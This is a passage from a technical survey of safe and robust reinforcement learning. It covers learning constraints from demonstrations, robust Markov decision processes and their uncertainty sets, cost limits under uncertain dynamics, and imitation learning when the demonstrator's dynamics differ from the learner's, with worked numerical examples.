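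In 2023, researchers learned constraints from a simulated robot on one task and used them to train it on another. The tasks were reaching a goal and pushing a box, both with hazards to avoid.

| Constraint learned from | Used for | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing a box | Reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing a box | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
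| Reaching a goal | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The constraint from the pushing task was too strict for reaching a goal and nearly eliminated the reward, while the constraint from the goal task was too lax for pushing and doubled the cost. Dropping rules may contribute to the second failure, since a place that has no benefit in one task can be attractive in another. Constraints transferred better between different robots on the same task. With the constraint from a wheeled car, the first robot had a reward of 12.2 and a cost of 41.0 on the goal task.

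Lindner and colleagues' result does not guarantee that Baert and colleagues' boxes are safe, although Baert and colleagues cite it for that purpose. They argue that it applies because a union of boxes is convex, but such a union is generally not convex. Two boxes can form an L, for example. The result also concerns totals over whole runs, whereas the boxes test single steps.

DIAL (2025) addresses new tasks by learning a distribution of costs for each state and action from demonstrations of several tasks. The distribution keeps any differences in how bold the demonstrators were. For a new task, the designer chooses a risk level, and the agent judges each action by the conditional value at risk of its cost, the same kind of average over the worst outcomes that BROIL uses. For example, suppose the limit is 0.5 and a manoeuvre has a cost of 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The manoeuvre is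 allowed if the average covers all outcomes, but forbidden if it covers only the worst tenth.

While it has only the demonstrated tasks, DIAL's policy also learns to explore as widely as possible within the learned limits, so that it has a better chance of finding a safe way to do a new task. Yoo and Seo report that DIAL was safer and succeeded more often than the methods they compared it with on control and navigation tasks. The risk level adjusts how cautiously the agent treats dangers already in the distribution, but it can't add a danger that no demonstrator had to avoid.

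### Learning without unsafe data

Most constraint learners find out what to forbid by watching a policy break the rules, either in a simulator or in a stored dataset. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate the violations inside a learned model instead. Their method, CF-KKT, needs only safe demonstrations and a known reward:

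1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrated transitions.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, add random noise to its actions, and use the model to predict where they would have led.
3. Compare the predicted reward, plus an estimate of what could follow, with the same quantity for the original actions.
4. If the altered version does better, treat it as a violation and train a network $\hat c(s,a)$ to be positive, on average, along it.

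The third step applies the field's central inference on a small scale. Suppose the demonstrator is optimal among safe behaviours and the predictions are exact. If an altered stretch were safe and did better, the demonstrator could have followed it and then continued safely for a higher return, which contradicts optimality. The altered stretch must therefore break the constraint somewhere. The comparison needs the estimate of what happens after the stretch, because without it, speeding up just before a wall would look like an improvement.

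The "KKT" in the name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of a smooth constrained problem under mild assumptions. In this problem they include

$$c(s_t,a_t)\le 0,\qquad \lambda_t\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_t\, c(s_t,a_t)=0$$

where $\lambda_t$ measures how strongly the constraint pushes back at step $t$. It can be positive only when the demonstrator is exactly at the boundary. If a small change of action would have increased the reward and the demonstrator didn't make it, some constraint must have been pushing back there, so the demonstration reveals a point on the boundary. CF-KKT trains $\hat c$ to satisfy a simplified version of these conditions on the demonstrations.

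When the designer knows the form of the constraint, the conditions alone can be enough to infer it. Zhang and colleagues used one demonstration per robot to estimate the position of a wall for two simulated robots, which were allowed only at positions of −3 or above. The estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for a four-legged robot. The second estimate wrongly forbids almost a metre, if the positions are in metres. An earlier method, ICSDICE, which also uses data from possibly unsafe policies, gave −3.99 for the four-legged robot and so allowed it well past the wall.

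CF-KKT itself assumes no particular form. On four mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions as a share of their combined area. This share averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. They then planned routes with the learned maps and measured the share of time the agent spent in forbidden places.

| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
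| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

Even with the true map, the agent sometimes cut corners because its controller didn't follow the planned route exactly. A correct constraint doesn't ensure a safe run unless the controller can keep to it.

They also tested five simulated robots with 50,000 demonstrated transitions each. ICSDICE received a further 200,000 from worse policies. CF-KKT reduced violations on all five robots, by 35% to 97%. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while the return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. IQ-Learn, a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, had few violations on that robot but a return of only 65, which counts against the view that such methods do equally well. The claim to use no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint.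 To train the final policies, Zhang and colleagues followed ICSDICE's procedure with stored transitions, after removing those the learned constraint marked as unsafe.

The method's second step is its weakest. It learns the dynamics only from the demonstrations, but the altered actions lead away from them, and the two systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed show that demonstrations can leave the dynamics there completely undetermined. If the model wrongly predicts that an altered action increases reward, CF-KKT forbids a harmless place. If it wrongly predicts that a violation that increases reward would reduce it, the altered stretch never enters the training set, and the dangerous place may remain allowed.

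## Robust Markov decision processes and their uncertainty sets

CF-KKT relies on a model of the dynamics in places where it has no data, and most of the planners in earlier sections simply take the dynamics as known. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces the known dynamics with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains all the dynamics the designer considers possible. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case:

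$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J_P(\pi)$$

where $J_P(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $P$. Researchers describe the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent called nature.

Max-min planning over rewards has the same form, but uncertain dynamics are harder to handle. Return is linear in the reward weights but not in the transition probabilities, because an agent that comes back to a state faces the same probabilities again. For example, if each step in the corridor takes the delivery robot to the landing with probability $f$, its occupancy of the landing is $9f/(1+0.9f)$.

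### Planning one state at a time

Robust MDPs date from the 1970s. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace their modern form to two papers of 2005, by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In both, nature chooses the transition probabilities for each state-action pair independently. Let $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ be the set of possible distributions over next states for the pair $(s,a)$, and let $v(s)$ be the best worst-case return from state $s$. These values satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

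$$v(s) = \max_a\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

The inner minimum finds the worst transition probabilities for one action, and the outer maximum picks the action that does best under its own worst case. To solve the equation, a planner starts with any guess for the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error falls at least tenfold every 22 rounds.

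Suppose an action can lead to three states with values 10, 5 and 0, and the estimated probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected value is 7.5. Suppose also that the absolute changes in the three probabilities can sum to at most 0.2. Any probability taken from one state must go to another and therefore counts twice, so at most 0.1 can move. In the worst case, it moves from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected value falls to 6.5.

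*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the allowed change is small, this loss equals the total change times half the gap between the best and worst values, which is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ here. If a second action is certain to lead to a state worth 7, a robust planner chooses it, while an ordinary planner still chooses the first action.

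Planning one state at a time works because nature's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choice for another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an MDP of its own, in which an "action" is a choice of transition probabilities for the current state. Finding the worst case is then an ordinary planning problem. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that for such sets nature gains nothing by changing its choice over time. The guarantee therefore still holds if the floor dries out during a run, as long as the dynamics stay inside the set at every step.

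### Sharing a budget across actions

An uncertainty set is state-action rectangular if the transition probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently. The name comes from the fact that the set contains every combination of these choices, as a rectangle contains every combination of its coordinates. Such a set can be too pessimistic because it allows the worst case for every action in a state at once. A state-rectangular, or state-wise, set also treats states independently, but it can limit the total change in transition probabilities across the actions in a state.

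Suppose a robot can choose between two actions that each succeed with an estimated probability of 0.8, and nature can reduce these probabilities by 0.4 in total. If the robot always takes the first action, nature applies the whole reduction to it and the robot succeeds with probability 0.4. If the robot chooses each action half the time, each reduction affects only half of its attempts. However nature divides the 0.4, the robot then succeeds with probability $0.8 - 0.4/2 = 0.6$.

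| Probability of taking the first action | Nature removes 0.4 in total | Nature removes 0.4 from each action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If each action has a separate allowance, the set includes dynamics in which both actions succeed with probability 0.4, so mixing them cannot help. The shared budget excludes those dynamics. Ou and Bi describe the difference as a game in which nature sees the robot's action before choosing the probabilities when the set is state-action rectangular, but must choose them before seeing the action when the set is state-wise.

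For state-wise sets, the robust Bellman equation has to include the probabilities of the actions:

$$v(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

If the budget limits the total change, as it does here, the best policy chooses evenly among the few best actions and ignores the rest. For example, a second action with an estimated success probability of 0.3 is not worth using, because an even mix would guarantee only $(0.8 + 0.3 - 0.4)/2 = 0.35$, while always taking the first action guarantees 0.4.

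The figure of 0.6 is an average over the robot's random choices. If the whole reduction falls on one action, half the attempts succeed with probability 0.4 and the other half with 0.8, so a designer who needs every attempt to be reliable gains little from mixing. The improvement also depends on the shared budget being realistic. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, observe that state-wise sets typically lead to better performance, for example when the designer estimates the set from data. That is plausible where the errors in different actions are independent and unlikely to be extreme together, but a wet floor could make every action worse at once.

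### Shared factors

State-wise sets can still be too pessimistic, because they leave out causes that affect several states. Suppose nobody knows how heavy the robot's load is. A heavy load makes the robot more likely to stall on a ramp, and a light one makes it more likely to skid on a wet floor. A state-wise set allows both risks to be high in the same run, although no single load would raise both.

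Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model common causes with factors. Each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states, and every pair combines the factors in known proportions $u^i_{sa}$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \sum_i u^i_{sa}\, w_i(s')$$

Suppose each action has a known probability of causing a slip, and a slip takes the robot either to the landing or back to its charging dock, with unknown probabilities. These unknown probabilities form one factor shared by the whole building. If each factor can vary independently of the others, and the reward doesn't depend on the next state, some deterministic policy is optimal and value iteration finds it.

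In 2018, Goyal and Grand-Clément found in two numerical examples that policies from their factor set were less conservative than those from a state-wise set. In 2024, however, Grand-Clément and his co-authors proved that under the same condition on rewards, a set with independent factors has the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is because the worst outcome of a slip is the same in every state. If the landing is worth less than the dock, nature sends every slip to the landing, whether or not it can choose separately for each state. The advantage in the 2018 examples must therefore have come from comparing the factor set with a state-wise set larger than the smallest one that contains it.

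The 2024 paper also proves that, if rewards may depend on the next state, planning one state at a time is possible in general only with state-wise sets, which include state-action rectangular sets.

### Arbitrary links between states

A set that links states in other ways, as the uncertain load does, can be much harder to plan for. Even computing the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément proves this using an agent that has no choices. The agent moves around a map of sites joined by one-way paths and earns a reward of 1 for each visit to the first site. Nature picks the transition probabilities along the paths. The probabilities out of each site must sum to 1, but so must the probabilities into it, which links the states.

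Nature does the most harm by delaying the trip back to the first site. The worst case is a tour that visits every other site exactly once before going back. Computing the worst-case return would therefore show whether the map has such a tour, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

The best policy may also need a memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, retold here with doors, a robot must use one of two doors on every trip, and the same one is always locked. A trip takes two steps and earns 1 if the robot gets through. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot without a memory does best by choosing at random each time, which earns 2.37. A robot that remembers its first attempt can use the open door from then on, and earns 4.29. The uncertainty set here contains only two dynamics, one for each door that could be locked. If it also contained every mixture of them, the worst case would be two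 doors that each open at random half the time, and a memory would be useless. The best policy never needs a memory if the state-wise set is convex, meaning it contains all such mixtures.

Despite these difficulties, linked sets have a statistical advantage. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, point out that, with a lot of data, the smallest sets likely to contain the true dynamics are non-rectangular ellipsoids. Suppose 100 independent estimates have normally distributed errors. To contain all the true values 95% of the time, a rectangular set must allow each error to reach about 3.5 standard errors, and in the worst case all 100 are that large at once. A sphere with the same coverage allows all 100 to reach only about 1.1 standard errors at once.

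Li and colleagues offer one algorithm that finds the exact worst case but is inefficient, and a faster one whose error grows as the set becomes less rectangular. A designer can also replace a linked set with the smallest state-wise set that contains it. The guarantee still holds because the larger set includes every model in the original, but the policy may be too cautious.

| Kind of set | What nature may choose | Best policy | Difficulty |
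|---|---|---|---|
| State-action rectangular | Transitions for each pair separately | Deterministic, no memory | Polynomial time for sets with flat sides and a fixed discount |
| State-wise and convex | Transitions for all of a state's actions together, separately from other states | May have to randomise, no memory | Polynomial time to any chosen accuracy, for common sets |
| Independent factors | Each factor separately | Deterministic, no memory, if rewards ignore the next state | Value iteration works under the same condition |
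| Arbitrary links | Any member of the set | May need randomness and a memory | NP-hard even for a fixed policy |

### Sizing the set from data

Most designers build the set around an estimate of the dynamics, with a radius that depends on how much data supports the estimate. Suppose the data contain $n$ independent transitions from a pair, and the designer puts an interval around the observed frequency of each of its $k$ possible next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the intervals for all $M$ pairs contain the true probabilities with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each one extends on both sides by

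$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2kM/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The table applies this formula to the action with next-state values 10, 5 and 0, assuming 100 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$. The observed frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first three rows.

| Observed transitions | Interval on each side | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.1 |
| 0 | No restriction | 0 |

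A hundred times as much data makes the intervals only ten times narrower. State-action pairs that the demonstrator rarely visited get large sets, and the set for a pair missing from the data contains every possible distribution. In the worst case, that pair leads to the worst state the designer considers reachable, so a robust planner usually avoids the pair if it has a better-known alternative. Syed and Schapire similarly treat rarely visited pairs as leading to a dead end, but here the caution increases gradually as the data become sparser. Transitions recorded from other policies also shrink the sets.

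Whenever the set contains the true dynamics, the policy's real return is at least its computed worst case, which is the minimum over the set. So if the set contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, this bound holds with probability at least 95%. But the intervals account only for sampling error under the conditions in which the data were recorded. Thousands of transitions on a dry floor give a small set that excludes the dynamics of a wet floor, so a designer who expects the dynamics to change must enlarge the set based on other information.

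The the choice of distance measure also affects which transitions an uncertainty set allows. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's algorithms handle sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the estimate, which is infinite if a distribution gives any probability to an outcome whose estimated probability is zero. Such a set therefore excludes every unobserved outcome, however large its radius. If the robot never fell down the stairs during the recordings, every distribution in the set gives a fall zero probability. Limits on the total change in probability can be too permissive, because they allow probability to move to any state, including one at the other end of the building. Kumar and colleagues exclude these jumps by keeping every transition with an estimated probability of zero at zero. For safety, the designer should rule out only physically impossible transitions, not every transition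 missing from the data.

### Combining robust dynamics with demonstrated actions

State-wise uncertainty sets have the same structure as ROIL's set of consistent policies, because in both, a restriction in one state doesn't affect the others. This makes the two ideas easy to combine. In each demonstrated state, the planner removes all actions except those demonstrated from the robust Bellman equation, then solves it as before. The resulting policy has the best worst-case return among policies that keep the demonstrated actions, but it doesn't minimise regret as ROIL does.

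These uncertainty sets also share a weakness because each recorded transition, like a demonstrated action in ROIL, applies only to its own state. A thousand transitions recorded in one grid cell don't shrink the uncertainty set for the next cell, even if both cells have the same floor. And if a demonstrated action becomes dangerous on a wet floor, a robust planner that isn't allowed to change that action can only compute a lower worst-case return.

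### Algorithmic advances in 2026

Several 2026 papers on strongly polynomial algorithms established how fast planners can solve rectangular robust MDPs. The number of arithmetic steps such an algorithm takes is at most polynomial in the size of the problem, regardless of how many digits the probabilities have. Ordinary MDPs with a fixed discount factor have had strongly polynomial algorithms since 2005.

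*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves the first of these results, for state-action rectangular sets that limit the largest change in any one probability. The algorithm is robust policy iteration, which alternates between computing the worst-case values of the current policy and switching to better actions. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) extends the result to sets that limit the total change, and proves hardness results for other $L_p$ norms. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that checking whether a fixed deterministic policy reaches a required worst-case return takes polynomial time for any state-action rectangular set with flat sides.

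*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) improves the earlier bounds and covers more kinds of uncertainty set, including those that weigh each change in probability by the distance between states. It also shows that a single linear program can represent the exact solution for any state-action rectangular set with flat sides. Earlier exact formulations were not convex, so standard solvers could not handle them reliably. However, the program's size can grow with the number of state-action pairs multiplied by the total length of the sets' descriptions. For sets that limit total change on ROIL's 40-by-40 grid, that product exceeds a hundred billion, so value iteration remains the practical choice.

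In general, a linear program can't compute the best policy exactly for state-wise sets. Grand-Clément describes a problem with two states and simple inputs in which the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, or about 0.73. A linear program with rational inputs always has a rational solution, so it can't give this probability exactly.

An approximate policy is enough in practice, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann found a much faster way to compute one. For state-wise sets in which the actions share a budget, they break each step of value iteration into simpler problems. The algorithm computes how much of the budget it takes to push each action's value down to a given level, then adjusts the level until these amounts add up to the budget. In the example with two actions, pushing both success probabilities down to 0.6 takes 0.2 each, which uses the whole budget of 0.4, so the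 answer is 0.6. Their algorithms were several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than planning with known dynamics.

They also stay accurate when the sets are large. Kumar and colleagues' formula is about as fast to evaluate, but it assumes that the allowed change is small. If an action can lead to states worth 10, 5 and 0, and the total allowed change is 1.8, the formula gives a worst-case value of $7.5 - 1.8 \times 5 = -1.5$, even though no next state is worth less than 0. Rarely demonstrated state-action pairs have sets of about this size.

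### Cost limits under every possible dynamics

A constrained MDP limits an expected cost, but a policy that meets the limit under the estimated dynamics may break it under others. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, require the limit to hold for every member of the uncertainty set. With $J^r$ for the total reward and $J^c$ for the total cost, the problem becomes

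$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J^r_P(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J^c_P(\pi) \le d$$

(They state the limit as a minimum for a "utility", which is equivalent.)

In the delivery robot example, each step on the landing has a cost of 1, and the limit is 2. The floor may now be anything from dry to so wet that one detour in five ends on the landing. The earlier policy, which takes the shortcut with probability 5/18, meets the limit exactly on a dry floor but has a cost of 2.75 on the wettest one. To meet the limit on every floor, the robot must reduce that probability to 7/72, or about 10%. If up to three detours in ten could end on the landing, even a robot that never took the shortcut would have a worst-case cost of 2.13, so no policy would meet the limit on every floor.

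The dynamics that give the lowest reward can differ from those that give the highest cost. On the errand that gives a reward of 1 for each step on the landing, the reward is lowest on the dry floor and the cost is highest on the wettest floor. The policy with probability 7/72 has a worst-case reward of 0.80 and a worst-case cost of 2, although no single floor produces both.

This makes the limit harder to replace with a penalty. In an ordinary constrained MDP, strong duality guarantees that, with the right weight on the cost, the penalised problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Sun and colleagues warn that strong duality may fail when the dynamics are uncertain. On this errand, subtracting the cost from the reward and then finding the worst case gives 0 for every policy on every floor, so the result doesn't distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones.

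Their algorithm, RCPO, therefore handles the reward and the limit in separate steps:

1. Estimate the worst dynamics for the current policy's reward, and look for a similar policy that does better under them.
2. Adjust the new policy so that it meets the cost limit under the worst dynamics for the cost.

The second step also lets training recover from a policy that breaks the limit, where methods that search only among nearby safe policies may find none. The algorithm works with continuous states, and its theorems bound how far each updated policy can exceed the limit under any dynamics in the set, but don't ensure that the excess is zero. In large problems the algorithm searches for the worst dynamics by gradient descent within a parametrised family, so it may underestimate how bad the worst case is.

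## When the dynamics differ from the demonstrator's

A robust MDP accounts for uncertain dynamics but assumes the designer already knows the reward and limits. If either has to be learned from demonstrations, a change in the dynamics causes problems earlier, when the learner is inferring the reward or limits. Demonstrations show the combined result of the demonstrator's choices and the environment's response, so a learner that assumes the wrong dynamics can mistake an unintended outcome for one the demonstrator chose.

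### Copying the demonstrator's accidents

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that tries to spend the same share of time in each state as the demonstrator did. This is feature matching with one feature per state, and the learner chooses the matching policy with the highest causal entropy. The demonstrator and the learner have the same states, actions, reward and starting point, but different dynamics. The learner ignores the recorded actions because it may need a different action to reach the same state.

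Their three-state example can be retold with a vehicle. The vehicle starts at a junction, where the reward is 0. One turn leads to a car park, where it stays and earns 1 per step. The other leads to a ditch, where it stays and loses 1 per step. The demonstrator drives on an icy road and the learner on a dry one. The demonstrator always turns towards the car park, but because of the ice, one attempt in ten ends in the ditch.

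To match the demonstrator's state frequencies, the learner must end up in the ditch in 10% of its runs. On a dry road it can do this only by steering into it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always turning towards the car park earns $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, while the matching policy earns $0.9 \times 9 - 0.1 \times 9 = 7.2$, so copying the demonstrator's accidents lowers the learner's return by 1.8.

Viano and colleagues also bound the loss in general. Let $\pi_1$ be the policy the learner would get from a demonstrator with the learner's own dynamics, and $\pi_2$ the policy it gets from the actual demonstrator. Let $D$ be the largest total change in next-state probabilities for any state-action pair, and $R$ the largest absolute reward. Then

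$$|J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D$$

At the junction, ice shifts 0.1 of probability from the car park to the ditch, so $D = 0.2$ and the bound is 18. The best policy earns 9 and the worst earns −9, a difference of 18, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy.

Viano and colleagues call the bound tight and offer this example as the proof. The example doesn't prove it, because the actual loss is $\gamma D/(1-\gamma)$, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of ten. A slightly different example does. Suppose the vehicle starts on a road and earns 1 for each step it is there. On ice, even the best action sends it into the ditch with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. On a dry road, it can stay on the road forever or drive into the ditch. The learner then loses

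$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}$$

| Chance of sliding at each step | Actual loss | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.47 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 1.65 | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.178 | 0.18 |

The loss approaches the bound as the chance of sliding shrinks, so the claim is correct for small differences in dynamics. The junction is a milder case because the vehicle faces the danger only once.

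Matching can also be impossible. A demonstrator who takes the detour on a dry floor never visits the landing, but a robot that slips on one detour in five can't avoid it completely. Viano and colleagues state a test for whether a matching policy exists, but it checks only whether the flow equations have a solution. Here they do, with a "probability" of 1.25 for the detour and −0.25 for the shortcut. A designer therefore also has to check that the solution contains no negative probabilities.

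### An opponent who sometimes takes control

Viano and colleagues' remedy is to train the learner alongside an opponent. At each step, with a probability $\beta$ that the designer sets, the opponent chooses the action instead of the learner and picks the most harmful one. Training repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the learner and the opponent together visit each state.
2. Lower the reward weight of states they visit more often than the demonstrator did, and raise the weight of states they visit less often.
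3. Under the new weights, find the best policy for the learner, with a bonus for randomness, and the most harmful policy for the opponent.

The designer then discards the opponent and deploys the learner's policy alone.

At the junction, an opponent with $\beta = 0.1$ drives into the ditch in one run out of ten. This already accounts for all of the demonstrator's visits to the ditch, so the learner matches the total by always turning towards the car park. Once the opponent is gone, the learner earns the full 9.

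If the opponent causes accidents less often than the ice did, with probability $\beta < 0.1$, the learner chooses the ditch with probability $(0.1-\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which raises the total probability of an accident to 0.1.

| Opponent's strength $\beta$ | Learner's chance of choosing the ditch | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary matching) | 10% | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

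With $\beta = 0.2$, the pair visits the ditch too often whatever the learner does, so training keeps lowering the ditch's weight and the learner still avoids it. An opponent that is too strong is harmless here, but in other settings it can make a learner give up reward to guard against disturbances that will not happen.

Viano and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the demonstrator's dynamics and setting $\beta$ to half the estimated distance $D$. They reason that an opponent of this strength can represent all dynamics within that distance, which form a state-action rectangular set. However, the underlying mixtures cover all these dynamics only if the learner's dynamics are deterministic. Suppose an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5, and $D$ is 0.2, so $\beta$ is 0.1. Mixing in arbitrary dynamics with weight 0.1 can only move each probability to between 0.45 and 0.55,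 but a total change of 0.2 allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The suggested $\beta$ may therefore be too small in a random environment. The opponent is also limited to actions the learner could take, while nature in a robust MDP can choose next states that no action leads to.

The evidence that the robust version is better comes from special cases and experiments. The theory doesn't show that it is better in general. The bound on its loss is $2\beta R/(1-\gamma)^2$ larger than the bound for ordinary matching, which makes it 38 at the junction instead of 18.

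In 2020, Viano and colleagues tested the method on five grids, one of which had a reward that depended on nearby coloured objects. Each move had a chance of putting the agent in a random cell, ranging from 0 to 20% for the demonstrator and from 0 to 10% for the learner. Ordinary matching did steadily worse as the demonstrator's moves became noisier, while the robust version stayed close to the performance of a policy computed from the true reward. When that noise was low, the robust version was sometimes slightly worse than ordinary matching. Setting $\beta$ too low brought back the steady decline, and setting it too high reduced performance a little.

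The opponent could not make the agent jump across the grid, so the test disturbances differed from those the method trains against. But the main graphs show the robust version at the best-performing of four strengths. Picking that strength requires the true reward, which a designer using demonstrations doesn't have.

### Reweighting demonstrations from the original dynamics

Viano and colleagues' learner needs a model or simulator of the environment where it will work. More recent methods try to prepare for unknown changes using only data from the original dynamics. One of them is BE-DROIL, the balance-equation method of Agrawal and colleagues, which first appeared in November 2025. It uses demonstrations alone and looks for the policy

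$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{E,P}}\big[L_\pi(s)\big]$$

Here $d_{E,P}$ is the distribution of states the demonstrator's policy would visit under dynamics $P$, and $L_\pi(s)$ measures how far the learner's action in state $s$ is from the demonstrator's. In the experiments, $L_\pi(s)$ is the squared difference between the two actions.

The learner can't sample from $d_{E,P}$, because nobody recorded the demonstrator under the changed dynamics. BE-DROIL gives each recorded transition $(s,a,s')$ a weight, so that the weighted data represents what the demonstrator might have experienced under other dynamics. The weights must satisfy the balance equation, which is the flow condition for occupancies in an MDP. Because each transition includes the next state, writing this condition doesn't require knowing the new transition probabilities. An earlier method, distributionally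 robust behaviour cloning (DRBC, 2023), has no balance equation, so it also guards against state distributions that no dynamics could produce.

Within these limits, an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the learner's error as large as possible. The solution for the divergence used in the experiments is

$$w(s,a,s') = \max\Big(0,\ 1 + \tanh^{-1}\frac{2e(s,a,s')}{\tau}\Big), \qquad e(s,a,s') = L_\pi(s) + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

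where $a'$ is an action from the demonstrator's policy, averaged over its possible choices. The function $Q$ enforces the balance equation and acts roughly like a prediction of future imitation error, while $\tau$ limits how far the weights can move. A transition with $e/\tau = 0.3$ gets a weight of 1.69, and one with $e/\tau = -0.3$ gets 0.31. Training alternates between updating $Q$ and $\tau$ and fitting the policy to the weighted demonstrations.

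Like any reweighting, this gives the learner no guidance in states missing from the demonstrations. The objective also keeps the demonstrator's policy fixed, so it rewards the learner for doing on a wet floor what the demonstrator did on a dry one. BE-DROIL therefore suits changes that affect how often the demonstrated states occur but not which actions are right in them.

The theory covers only small changes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if each transition distribution changes by at most $\rho'$ in total variation, the distribution over recorded triples changes by at most $\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. Total variation is half the total change in probability, so it is never more than 1. With the discount of 0.99 from their experiments, a $\rho'$ of 0.01 already raises the bound to 1, which allows any distribution. Their simulated robots move deterministically, so a heavier limb or stronger gravity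 generally leads to a different next state with certainty, which is a total variation of 1. The uncertainty set behind the method therefore gives no guarantee for the changes they tested.

They trained on 2,000 to 8,000 samples per robot, and averaged returns over 100 runs for each change.

| Simulated robot | What changed | Result for BE-DROIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Gravity, joint damping, thigh stiffness | Better than cloning and DRBC |
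| Ant | Ankle and hip stiffness, motor range | Better than cloning and DRBC |
| Walker2d | Gravity, motor range, foot damping | Better than cloning and DRBC |
| HalfCheetah | Back stiffness | Better than cloning and DRBC |
| HalfCheetah | Joint damping, friction | Worse than DRBC when the changes were large |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute the last result to tuning, because DRBC had separate settings for each robot while BE-DROIL used one set chosen on Ant. They report that preliminary retuning largely closed the gap. In deployment, a designer would also have to choose settings before knowing what will change.

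### Robust task inference with a pretrained model

Training a robust policy from scratch for every task takes hours. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (May 2026) move the robust step to the end of a longer process in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*. They start with a behaviour foundation model, which learns a family of policies $\pi_z$ from exploratory data without rewards. Each policy has its own task vector $z$ of 50 numbers. To imitate a new demonstrator, the learner keeps the model fixed and searches only for a suitable $z$.

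The model stores two learned functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product approximates how much time the agent will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_z$:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\phi(s')$$

where $\phi$ is the distribution of states in the exploratory data. Since a return is a weighted sum of such visits, the model can estimate the return for a new reward without retraining. This is why one pretrained model can serve many tasks.

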